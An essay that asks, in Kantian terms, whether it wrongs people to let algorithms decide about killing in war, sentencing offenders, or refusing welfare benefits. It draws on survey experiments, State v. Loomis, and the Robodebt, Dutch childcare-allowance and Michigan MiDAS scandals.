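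5. An autonomous weapon is incapable of having duties, because it cannot appreciate the value of human life or recognise moral rules as moral.
6. An officer's permission to attack does not include permission to hand the task to something that could never have received it.
7. Therefore an officer who kills enemy soldiers with an autonomous weapon violates a right that they never gave up.

Skerker and colleagues illustrate the sixth step with civilian examples. A client who shows her accountant her financial records has not allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive cannot pass his authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. The agreement is only a model, and no soldier signs it, but they think that anyone who enlists accepts a role with these terms attached. The terms are narrow, because if a soldier simply waived his right to life, any civilian could permissibly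 kill him.

On this account, the officer breaks an agreement with equals. Enemy soldiers may kill one another on the same terms, and the officer's victims gave up their protection against attack only to people in that relationship with them. A judge and a burglar have no such relationship, because the burglar may not lock up the judge, and the judge does not accept a risk of prison in return for the power to impose it. The same is true of an official and a claimant, or a recruiter and an applicant. If autonomous weapons are wrong because their use breaches an agreement among combatants, using software in a court or an office cannot be wrong for that reason.

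The reasoning behind the agreement is harder to confine to war, because its second step concerns the police, who can arrest people without killing them. Suppose people give up their right to liberty only to officials who can have duties. A program that imposes a prison term would then act without permission, and the state would wrong the burglar even though it had broken no agreement between equals. The benefit claimant and the job applicant would still have no complaint. The claimant does not qualify under the rules and the applicant has no right to the job, so neither had to give up a right for the refusal to be permissible.

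Skerker and colleagues do not extend their account in this way, and a defender of sentencing software could reject the extension. On a common view of punishment, the burglar forfeited his liberty by committing the crime rather than ceding it to anyone. Even so, because of the step about the police, the account gives less support for treating killing as special than it first appears to.

There are doubts about it in war as well. Many philosophers deny that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause have any right to kill, and without equal permissions on both sides there is no agreement to breach. Skerker and colleagues aim to explain why so many people recoil from autonomous weapons, not to convince these critics, although one of the three admits to finding death by robot no worse than death by terrorist. They also concede that a simple weapon may be just a tool its user kills with, so their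 objection applies only to machines sophisticated enough to do the targeting themselves.

### Four test cases

An autonomous weapon kills people, is meant to harm them, and is used in war. Each of the following four cases lacks at least one of these features. In all four, a machine makes the decision alone and gets it right.

| Case | Does the person die? | Does the system aim to harm the person? | Does it happen in war? |
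|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon that stuns and captures enemy soldiers | No | Yes | Yes |
| An automated death sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| An automated refusal of life-saving treatment | Yes | No | No |
| An automated twenty-year prison sentence | No | Yes | No |

Soldiers would much rather face the stun weapon than a lethal one, which makes it easy to misjudge. It should be compared with human soldiers who stun and capture people. If a machine picks out a man by his heat and movement, chases him across a field and knocks him unconscious, he could still object that nobody considered him, though his complaint seems smaller than the dead soldier's. Heyns suggests dropping "lethal" from the usual name for these weapons, partly because similar issues arise when police use less-lethal force. Likewise, if soldiers in the combatants' agreement give up their right against capture only to human enemies,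 a machine that captures them wrongs them too.

An automated death sentence seems at least as bad as killing by an autonomous weapon. The prisoner is in custody and threatens nobody, and the court has months or years in which someone could read the file, whereas an army can sometimes plead that it had no time. Because the sentence has nothing to do with war, it cannot breach an agreement among combatants, so such an agreement can explain at most part of what is wrong with killing by algorithm.

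Suppose a program refuses a patient the only drug that could save him because the hospital's rules reserve it for people more likely to benefit. He dies, as the condemned prisoner does, but many readers will probably find this less disturbing than the death sentence. Transplant services in several countries already use formulas to rank patients for organs, though surgeons still decide whether to accept each organ. Haiden draws a related distinction. If a hiring algorithm rejects a man who then takes his own life in despair, it has decided whether to employ him, not whether he should live. The hospital's program comes closer to killing, since the drug's purpose is to keep the patient alive. But the disease kills him, and nobody wants him dead. If there is a special wrong, it must therefore lie in deliberate killing, not just in making a decision that leads to a death.

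That makes the twenty-year sentence the most useful comparison, because it differs little from the death sentence except that the prisoner lives. In both cases a court deliberately imposes hardship on a man for what he did, and no human considers whether he should suffer it. The prisoner facing twenty years could make the same complaint as the condemned man, in the same words, which he could not do if deliberate killing by machine were a different wrong. Heyns, too, mentions both kinds of sentence together and calls them unthinkable.

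There is some legal evidence that killing is a different kind of wrong. Heyns reports that human rights law widely treats a mandatory death penalty as a violation of the right to life, because the legislature decides in advance and no judge can consider the particular case. Yet many countries fix minimum prison terms by law, and some require a life sentence for every murder. Lawyers seem to insist on individual consideration before an execution but not before imprisonment. However, we would expect the same pattern if the demand for individual consideration grew with the harm and became absolute for the most severe harms.

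On balance, the cases favour the view that death makes the same wrong more serious. They rest on intuitions that not everyone will share, but the twenty-year sentence is hard to explain any other way.

### Decisions that judge a person

Some non-lethal decisions arguably need a human decision-maker more than killing in war does. Heyns explains that the laws of war let commanders attack people because of the group they belong to, without identifying anyone who poses an immediate threat. A sniper who sees a soldier on his way to the front has to decide whether the man is an enemy and whether he has surrendered, but not why he enlisted or whether he is to blame for the war. A judge has to decide what a burglar did, how far he was to blame and what he deserves, and, on some views of punishment, must then communicate that judgment to him. If treating people as ends means taking them seriously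 as individuals, sentencing requires more of this than lawful killing in war does.

When a decision doesn't kill the person, his relationship with the institution that made it also continues. The burglar serves his sentence and then returns to live among the people in whose name the court imposed it. The benefit claimant will have to deal with the same office next year. Both must live with the knowledge that nobody considered them, whereas the soldier who is killed never finds out.

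An objector has two good answers. People can wrong someone who never finds out, as an unfaithful husband wrongs his wife even if he hides the affair forever. A continuing relationship also gives officials the chance to put things right, which nobody can do for a soldier who has been killed.

The size of the loss and the need to judge an individual are separate reasons for wanting a human to decide. Killing in war involves the greatest possible loss but very little judgment of the individual, while most sentencing involves a smaller loss and much more judgment. Both reasons apply to a death sentence, which may be why hardly anyone proposes automating it.

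### Where official texts draw the line

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text its member states adopted in 2021, singles out life-and-death decisions, which it says people should not, as a rule, cede to AI systems. But it also asks for a final human determination where a decision's effects are irreversible or difficult to reverse. That would arguably include a long prison sentence, and it might include an eviction.

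The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said in its General Comment 36 (2018) that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgement" raise difficult questions about the right to life. It said states should not develop and use them, in war or in peace, until their use is shown to comply with international law. Shany (2024), who was on the Committee when it issued the comment, reads this in *To Use AI or Not to Use AI?* as a call for a moratorium rather than an outright ban. Shany thinks the Committee might one day accept such weapons if the evidence and safeguards were good enough.

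General Comment 36 interprets the right to life, so it would have left out prison terms and pensions whatever the Committee's members thought of them. We can therefore infer little from its focus on death. Shany links the argument from dignity to a broader right, now emerging outside military law, not to be subject to automated decisions on significant matters. Shany also finds the line between lethal and non-lethal military AI hard to maintain. The ban that the ICRC proposed in 2021 does not rely on that line. It would cover autonomous weapons that apply force against people, including stun weapons.

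### What people say they object to

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), the psychologists Bigman and Gray tested whether people find it less acceptable for a machine than for a human to make a serious moral decision. They ran a series of online experiments with people in the United States and Canada. In most of them, one group read about a human making a decision and another read about a machine making it. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the human or the machine should be allowed to decide. Four of the comparisons came out as follows.

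| Decision | Rating for a human | Rating for a machine | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| Risky surgery after which a child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |

Parole is the only decision here in which nobody's life is directly at stake, yet its gap is as large as any other. The smallest gap is for surgery, where the patient dies but everyone involved is trying to help him. Both results fit poorly with the view that people mind the death itself.

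The exact ranking means little, because the stories differed in other ways. The parole story compared a computer with a committee of experts and mentioned the emotional testimony of victims, which may have made a human seem especially necessary. In the drone and surgery stories, participants learned that the decision had ended badly and that the machine had no compassion. When Bigman and Gray repeated the drone experiment without mentioning compassion, the gap shrank only slightly, to 1.03.

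Fear of bad results does not explain the aversion either. Even when the child recovered completely, participants rated the doctor at 3.43 and the machine at 2.71. The aversion seems to come partly from a belief that machines cannot think properly or feel. But giving the machine an expressive voice and having it describe its own emotions did not make participants significantly more willing to let it decide.

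Many participants would still choose a computer over a doctor if the computer were more accurate. When each was right 75 per cent of the time, 7 per cent chose the computer. When the computer was right 95 per cent of the time, 72 per cent chose it. A committed Kantian would not switch so easily. In another experiment, 64 of 100 people wanted a doctor who took the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone, and only 4 wanted the computer to decide.

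Bigman and Gray did not test whether people are equally averse to machines making trivial decisions, so they may have partly measured a general dislike of automation. Their participants answered before chatbots became familiar, and attitudes may have changed since.

A much larger survey from January 2026 does suggest that people set killing apart, at least among military uses of AI. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six lethal and non-lethal uses, ranging from advising humans to acting alone. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less willing than others to support fully autonomous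 killing, but the objection had little bearing on their view of military AI as a whole.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes a similar pattern in a study whose participants accepted AI for military logistics but not for lethal decisions. It also cites a finding that human oversight may matter less to public acceptance of military AI than researchers had assumed.

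The six uses in the survey by Jungherr and colleagues were all military, so the answers cannot show whether people would object more to a machine that kills soldiers than to one that sends offenders to prison. The parole experiment comes closer to that comparison, but its participants judged whether the machine should be allowed to decide, not whether its decision would wrong or insult the prisoner.

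## Is it wrong to let an algorithm sentence an offender?

Kant discussed punishment directly, so sentencing is the easiest of the three cases to compare with his own views. In the *Doctrine of Right*, the legal half of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argued that a court may punish a man only because he has committed a crime, and never merely to promote some other good, for him or for society. The court must find him punishable before anyone may consider what use his punishment might have. Duindam, in *How can punishment be justified?*, reads Kant as saying that usefulness should not affect the length of the sentence either, so that the offender gets exactly what he deserves. Kant imagines a medical college that proposes to spare a condemned prisoner if he agrees to dangerous experiments. He thinks a court would reject the proposal with contempt, even though physicians might learn a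 lot from the experiments.

### Punishing people for what they might do

Much of the controversy over algorithms in criminal courts concerns programs that predict who will offend again. Suppose two men commit the same burglary and have the same record, but a program gives one two extra years because he is younger and has no job, and people like him reoffend more often. The court imposes those two years to protect other people from something he may never do, not to punish the burglary, so on Kant's view it uses him merely as a means to their safety. He may also not be responsible for being out of work. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, suggest that when the stakes are high, people could reasonably refuse to endorse a system that holds them to account for things they are not responsible for.

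A judge who assessed the same man and added two years for the same reasons would treat him no better. If the extra time is wrong, it is wrong because of the reason for adding it, whether a judge or a program works out the amount. A program could also calculate only what a burglary of that kind deserves, without predicting what the offender will do.

Some interpret Kant less strictly. Brooks (2009), in *Kant's Theory of Punishment*, argues that Kant demanded retribution for breaches of the moral law but let consequences count when someone breaks the law of the state. A common compromise today is to set a range of sentences by desert and use predicted risk to choose a sentence within it. This dispute would exist without computers, so the best way to find out whether automation adds a wrong of its own is to assume that the program gives the burglar the sentence he deserves.

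### Blame

A fine and a tax can cost someone the same amount, but the fine also expresses blame. Killing an enemy soldier does not express blame, which is one reason to think that punishment needs a human more than killing in war does.

The philosopher Antony Duff has developed this idea furthest. His communicative theory of punishment holds that punishment should communicate censure to an offender in the hope that he will come to see what he did and repent of it. It has to address him as someone who can understand and answer the charge, and who remains free to reject it. This theory suggests an argument against sentencing by machine.

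1. A prison sentence blames the offender, and its length expresses how much.
2. Only somebody who can hold other people responsible can blame them.
3. A program cannot hold anyone responsible.
4. Therefore, when a program fixes the length of a sentence, nobody has decided how much to blame the offender.

A defender of the program could reply that people have already blamed the burglar, since a legislature made burglary a crime and a human court convicted him. A judge could also read out the program's sentence in open court and add a rebuke of her own. But if the burglar asked her why he got six years and not four, she could only refer him to the program. Nothing he said would change her mind about the length of the sentence, because she never formed a view on it. On Duff's theory, the exchange would then lack one of its two sides.

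*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia 2022) cites two legal philosophers who put a similar weight on the offender's chance to answer. Lon Fuller thought court decisions differ from other kinds in that the people they affect can present evidence and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron holds that legal procedure treats people with respect because it assumes they have their own view of how the law applies to them. Fuller's condition no longer clearly rules out machines, since a language model can respond to each point in an offender's plea. It is harder to say whether the model would be respecting or blaming him by doing so, and premise 3 of the argument simply assumes that it could not hold him responsible.

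Herbert Morris's "Persons and Punishment" (1968), another well-known essay, gives weaker support to opponents of automation. Morris argued that people have a right to punishment because it is better than the alternative he imagined, a society that regards every crime as a symptom and treats the criminal until he is cured. The treatment might be kind, but nobody would take his choices seriously. This is a strong objection to sentencing by risk score, which also uses a crime mainly as a sign of what the offender will do next, but a very weak one to a program that applies a published tariff to what he chose to do.

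Kant wrote that a court, and not anyone's "private judgment", must apply the principle of retribution. He was ruling out private revenge and had no reason to ask whether a court must have people in it, so his text doesn't settle whether an algorithm may sentence an offender.

### Bearing the moral weight

The fullest recent argument for human sentencing comes from the American philosopher Christine Susienka in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026). She sets aside weapons and driverless cars, where there may be no time for a human to step in, and considers judges and doctors, who usually have time. Her argument relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall (1977) called recognition respect, which people can claim simply for being persons, unlike esteem, which they have to earn. A burglar may deserve no esteem, but he has as strong a claim to recognition respect as his victim does.

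1. Every person has a claim to recognition respect.
2. When a decision will change someone's life, recognition respect requires somebody to bear its moral weight. That means endorsing the decision for this particular person, aware of what it will do to his life.
3. An AI system cannot bear this weight, because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability.
4. An official who merely reports the system's output does not bear it either.
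5. Therefore people who leave such a decision to an AI system deny the person recognition respect, even if the decision is correct.

Susienka thinks this matters most where someone's role already gives them duties to the person. A doctor owes care to her patients, and a judge owes justice and respect to the defendants in her courtroom. Writers on autonomous weapons often worry that nobody will be responsible when a machine errs. In court it is clear who is responsible, because sentencing is the judge's job, and her fault is that she left it to an algorithm.

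Much depends on what bearing the weight involves. Susienka writes that a life-changing decision about somebody "ought not leave us cold". If judges have to feel something, then a tired magistrate on her thirtieth case of the day often fails to meet this standard, as does a conscientious judge hardened by long experience. If they only have to think about the offender in front of them and take responsibility for the result, most judges can meet it, but so could one who read a program's proposal, thought it over and agreed. The second reading is more plausible, and it makes the argument nearly the same as the premise that somebody must weigh the case first.

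Darwall's idea of recognition respect does not by itself obviously show that a human judge must pass sentence. To show someone recognition respect is, roughly, to give proper weight in one's thinking to the fact that he is a person. Legislators who took great care over a sentencing program and thought hard about what prison does to people could say that they had done this for every offender at once. Susienka replies that a system could treat everyone the same and still leave each defendant without a judge who recognises him as an equal in a vulnerable position. The judge's role supports this reply, because it carries duties to the particular defendant, whereas legislators have duties to offenders in general.

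But if a state abolished the role of sentencing judge, no judge would be neglecting her duty. Perhaps the duty would pass to the state, just as a hospital that abolished the job of nurse would still have to comfort dying patients. But then an objector has to show that offenders are entitled to a judge's attention as well as to a just sentence, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

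Susienka also argues that handing over these decisions harms the people who hand them over. Judges who have to apply a harsh law to one person after another keep asking whether the law is right, and citizens who take part in such decisions still feel responsible for their society. This worry would remain even if the burglar had no complaint. But it is partly a prediction, and people who read about the program's sentences in the newspaper might still ask whether they were too long.

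She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and she would not stop a defendant from choosing an AI judge, for instance because courts in his country have long been biased against people like him. On her view, then, an offender can waive human judgment. That fits the idea that he has a right to it better than the idea that machine sentencing violates his dignity, which Kant thinks nobody can give away.

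### Equal treatment

Defenders of machine judges have mostly pointed to the faults of human ones. Chen and his co-authors collect several of these arguments. In 1977 the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato wrote that computers, unless programmed to be biased, would give the same result on the same facts whatever the race, wealth or talents of the people in court. David Pannick, a British barrister, has wondered whether a computer program might make sentences more consistent, keep out irrelevant factors and save money on appeals.

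They also argue that human judges are harder to inspect. The reasons a judge gives may not be the ones that led to the decision. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan points out that nobody can reliably test a judge for bias by giving her the same case twice, once with a white defendant and once with a black one. A program can be tested this way in seconds.

The obvious objection is that the software may be biased. COMPAS, a risk assessment program that many American courts use, has wrongly marked black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, according to Susienka, although its owner disputes many of the criticisms. This is a strong objection to COMPAS, but it would not apply to the burglar's program, because we are assuming that it gets his sentence right.

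Kant gives the defenders some support. His principle of punishment is equality, which on Duindam's reading means that two people who commit equally wrong acts should receive identical punishments. If one judge gives a burglar two years and another judge gives a second burglar four for the same crime, at least one of the burglars has a Kantian complaint. Kant also doesn't help objectors who want judges to be free to show mercy, since he thought it unjust to punish someone less than he deserves.

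Still, equal treatment does not answer the burglar's complaint that nobody considered him. Telling him that nobody considered the other burglars either would not help. But the defenders can show that when a state insists on human judges, sentences are unequal and other offenders suffer as a result. If the gap in fairness were large enough, it could outweigh the burglar's claim, unless the objector holds that such claims can never be outweighed.

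### Sentences fixed in advance

Governments automated some sentencing long before they had software. A mandatory sentence fixes the penalty for a crime by statute. A guideline grid is a table with the seriousness of the offence down one side and the offender's criminal record along the other, and the judge finds the range of months where the two meet. The US federal grid has 43 rows and six columns. Until 2005 federal judges largely had to follow it, and they must still consult it.

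A sentencing grid is an algorithm on paper. If the law binds a judge to a single figure, she decides nothing about the length of the sentence. If a program looked up the same figure instead, the offender would lose only the experience of hearing the sentence from a judge.

Heyns's comparison of autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty can also be used to argue against mandatory prison sentences. If an automated prison sentence wrongs a burglar because nobody considered his circumstances, then a mandatory one wrongs him too, and many democracies have wronged offenders in this way for generations. An objector can accept that, and some people do oppose mandatory terms for this reason. An objector who thinks mandatory terms are acceptable needs to find a relevant difference between them and automated sentences.

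A mandatory scheme differs in some ways from a program that has learned its rule from thousands of past sentences. Legislators choose the scheme's numbers in public, and voters can ask them why, but perhaps nobody chose the program's rule or could state it. A burglar can also look up a fixed penalty before he breaks in, which respects his choices in the way Morris cared about. And under a mandatory scheme someone still has to judge what he did. Whether he knew that the family was asleep upstairs, for example, may move him to another row of the grid.

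Only the last of these differences is about having a human present. The others separate rules that people have chosen and published from rules that they have not. So a program that applies a published tariff to facts found by a human court is about as objectionable as the tariff itself. The objection to automation is strongest where the law gives a range, say two to eight years, and expects somebody to judge what the offender deserves within it. If a program makes that choice alone, the offender loses the human judgment that the law would otherwise have given him.

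### *State v. Loomis*

The best-known court ruling on algorithms in sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included a COMPAS assessment.

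COMPAS draws on an offender's criminal file and an interview, and compares him with a group of people with similar histories. It scores the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime and of violent crime, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge refused probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half.

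Loomis argued that this denied him due process in three ways. He could not check the accuracy of the scores, because the company kept its method secret. He had a right to an individual sentence, but the scores described a group. And the program took his sex into account. An expert witness added that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

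The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider COMPAS scores within limits, and that the scores had not determined the outcome because the judge had independent reasons for it. He had said that he would have passed the same sentence without the scores. According to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* in Today's General Counsel, judges may use a score to consider an offender for an alternative to prison or to set the terms of his probation, but not to lengthen or shorten a sentence. The scores must also come with written warnings that the method is secret, that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin and that some studies raise the possibility that it overstates the risk black offenders pose.

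The rule about length is surprisingly close to Kant's view, because it lets prediction influence how the state deals with an offender but not how much punishment he gets. But the choice between prison and probation is often the most important part of a sentence. The report on Loomis included a warning that risk scores were not meant to decide whether somebody goes to prison, yet the judge cited them when he ruled out probation.

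The ruling decides less about automation than its fame suggests, because a human judge sentenced Loomis, gave reasons and heard his lawyer object. The court stressed that the scores were not decisive, which implies that it would have found it harder to accept a sentence determined by the software. But judges may follow a score more closely than they admit.

### Courts in 2025 and 2026

Courts still use AI mainly to advise judges. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on judges who receive such advice and found that it had a modest effect or none on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This should reassure people who fear that software already decides sentences in practice. But advice that changes few decisions also cannot make sentences much more consistent, as some had hoped it would.

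Other uses are spreading faster. The Nation (2026) reports that courts in Argentina use ChatGPT to draft rulings. China has made AI in the courts a national priority, and gives judges systems that find similar past cases and propose a judgment. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, compare Chinese courts with those of the United States, Britain and Australia, and warn that official principles such as "transparency" and "fairness" mean very different things in China than in the other three countries. The meaning of a promise of human control may vary just as much between countries.

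Estonia's justice ministry said in 2022 that it was not developing an AI judge, although discussions of this question, including one in The Nation, often describe the country as having robot judges. The plan journalists had described concerned small claims of up to €7,000 and would not have involved prison sentences. French law forbids courts to base a judgment of someone's behaviour on automated profiling.

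### The robot court experiments

Criminal courts have no machine judges to study, so Chen and colleagues asked Americans to imagine some. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 people a story about a man called John Smith. In one version he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera, in another he asks for bail on a drug charge, and in a third he awaits sentence for manslaughter because a bank teller died of a heart attack when he robbed her. He loses in every version, and in the third he gets the maximum sentence of fifteen years.

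The researchers also randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had reached the result. At the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. Participants then rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower on average. The gap was 0.35 for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the prison sentence, but the differences between these gaps could easily be due to chance. Someone who holds the Kantian objection would expect much more resistance to a machine that imposes fifteen years in prison than to one that refuses a refund, and the study found no clear sign of this.

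A second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. The overall gap was 0.58 points. The averages below follow from figures Chen and colleagues report.

| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

A hearing made both human and algorithmic judges seem fairer, but it helped the human at least as much, so the gap in perceived fairness did not shrink when both gave hearings. It narrowed from about 0.5 points to 0.3 when only the algorithm gave one. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the algorithm gave a hearing and reached its decision in a way people could follow, and the human did neither.

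The researchers also tried to explain why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, and beliefs about how thoroughly the judge considered the facts for 27 per cent. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and beliefs about whether John felt able to voice his arguments for only 2 per cent. These estimates depend on strong, untestable assumptions. If they are roughly right, much of the resistance should fade as machines improve. But the participants were bystanders who rated fairness, and nobody asked them whether the algorithm had shown John any respect.

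Later work points to an easier way to close the gap. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 people that included a human judge who consults an algorithm but has the final say. This removed the gap even when the judge barely looked at the case, but only narrowed it for black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, likewise found that people rated mixed decisions much like human ones.

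This result has different implications for different versions of the Kantian objection. If automated sentencing is wrong because people take it as an insult, having a judge glance at the screen and sign may be enough to fix it. If it is wrong because nobody has thought about the offender, the judge's signature doesn't fix it and may hide the problem from him.

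## Is it wrong to let an algorithm refuse welfare benefits?

An official handling a disability claim has to decide only whether the claimant qualifies under the rules, whereas a judge sentencing a burglar has to decide what the burglar deserves. An official who refuses a claim isn't blaming the claimant, because people who have done nothing wrong can fail to qualify.

So the argument from blame, one of the better arguments for human judges, does not apply when the office simply refuses a claim, but it does when the office accuses the claimant of fraud. That accusation means she lied to get money, and software may make it before any court has heard her.

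### What Kant thought the state owes the poor

In the *Doctrine of Right* (6:326), Kant argued that people form a state partly to support members who cannot support themselves. He concluded that the government may tax the wealthy to meet the basic needs of the poor, and he preferred taxes to voluntary gifts. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in *Force and Freedom* (2009), explains this by the way poverty makes people dependent on whether others choose to help them. Public support replaces that dependence with a right to assistance.

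A Kantian can argue in favour of automation, because a claimant with a right to support does not have to charm anybody. If her money depended on an official's sympathy, she would be close to the position of a beggar again.

The passage could also support an objection to automated refusals. Kant's state owes support to people who cannot support themselves, and eligibility rules only approximate that group. The woman in the benefit case might not qualify under the rules and still have no way to live. Software that applied the rules perfectly would then refuse her, and the state would fail in its duty. The rules would be at fault, but an official who read her file might notice the problem and tell somebody.

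### Three scandals

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then left her job to study and claimed a student benefit. The system would average her income to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden that amount every fortnight she was on the benefit. Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, whose court case in 2019 led the government to admit that such debts were invalid.

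People whose figures did not match received a letter asking them to explain. If they could not, sometimes because the payslips were years old, the system treated the averages as correct and sent a bill. According to the Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It promised refunds and paid a further A$112 million in a settlement. In June 2026, Beach approved another settlement of up to A$548.5 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

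The averages were nearly always wrong. Peter Whiteford studied the data for the Royal Commission on the scheme and summarised his report for Austaxpolicy. He found that only a small share of recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year, from under 3 per cent to 10 per cent depending on the benefit. The method could therefore hardly ever establish how much someone owed, although these figures aren't an error rate for the debts, since some people did owe money.

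People made the decisions that mattered most. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled another department while preparing the proposal for cabinet, and that a second official misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet. Tribunal members reviewing individual cases rejected averaging about 29 times, but the department kept using it. According to Services Australia, the scheme began as a manual process. Automation let it grow, and LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by late 2016.

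Politicians also supplied much of the contempt. Most of the letters concerned debts, not fraud, but Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the Royal Commission found that ministers' talk blurred the difference between honest mistakes and cheating. It concluded that Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The message argument holds that automation can express contempt, but here the software was only part of the message.

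Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents on childcare allowance as fraudsters. An early official estimate put the number at 26,000. From 2013, a risk model trained on past cases scored applications. Officials checked the highest-scoring ones themselves, but didn't know why they had scored highly. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in the model.

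If an official found a fault, such as a missing signature, the office often demanded back the whole year's allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros. There is no single error rate for the affair, partly because many parents had made small mistakes that were nothing like fraud. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts, which had upheld the all-or-nothing approach until 2019. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised €30,000 to each parent it had wronged.

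Michigan's unemployment benefit system, MiDAS, came closest to accusing people automatically, because from October 2013 to August 2015 it could make a finding of fraud with no employee involved. Workers who sued over it, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), said it spread their earnings evenly over several weeks, much as Robodebt did, and sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to anyone whose figures did not match. Many never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they had stopped using. The system recorded anyone who did not reply within ten days as a fraudster, and the state could demand the money back plus a penalty of four times the amount.

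The agency later reviewed these findings and reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that involved an employee. It refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. Employees may have handled different kinds of cases, so the lower rate does not prove that they prevented errors, and the findings they took part in were still wrong nearly half the time. It was also people who had decided that a failure to reply would count as guilt.

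| | Was the result inaccurate? | Did claimants have to disprove the accusation? | Was human attention missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Usually, because most recipients' earnings varied | Yes | Largely, because the system raised debts automatically |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Often, because officials treated slips as fraud | Yes | No, but officials gave little weight to parents' circumstances |
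| MiDAS | In about 70 per cent of the findings reviewed | Yes | Completely in 40,195 cases, partly in the rest |

An auditor could condemn all of this without appealing to Kant. The Dutch case is also a problem for the Kantian objection, because people read the files and the parents fared no better. If claimants have a right to a human decision, the person deciding must be able and willing to depart from what the system suggests. Australian staff often were not able to. *Robodebt* (2022), which reproduces part of a Senate committee's report, describes a woman with a brain injury who kept getting calls demanding repayment while her debt was under review. Staff told her advocate that the computer was making the calls and that they could not override it.

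### Error without disrespect, and disrespect without error

A fraud detector can be quite accurate and still flag more honest claims than fraudulent ones. Suppose an office receives a million claims, of which 1 per cent are fraudulent, and its software catches 95 per cent of the fraud but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest claims. It would flag 9,500 fraudulent claims and 19,800 honest ones.

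| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Honest claims | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

About two-thirds of the flagged claims are honest because honest claims far outnumber dishonest ones. To cut that share to one in twenty, the rate of false flags would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.05 per cent.

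These errors alone do not show disrespect. Human inspectors with the same success rate would flag the same number of honest people, and if a flag only prompts an official to open a file, most of those people lose very little. At half an hour a file, about nine officials could check all 29,300 in a year. But if the managers know these figures and send out 29,300 accusations without checking the files, because that is cheaper, they are knowingly calling nearly 20,000 honest people liars to save nine salaries. If anything is a Kantian wrong, that is, and the managers commit it whatever tool they use.

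Suppose the software makes no errors. It flags the 10,000 fraudulent claims and no others, and it refuses ordinary claims only when they fall outside the rules. A claimant whom it correctly accuses of fraud may still have an excuse, such as a violent partner who made her lie on the form, and somebody should hear it before deciding how much to blame her. A claimant who is refused because she is ineligible has much less to complain about.

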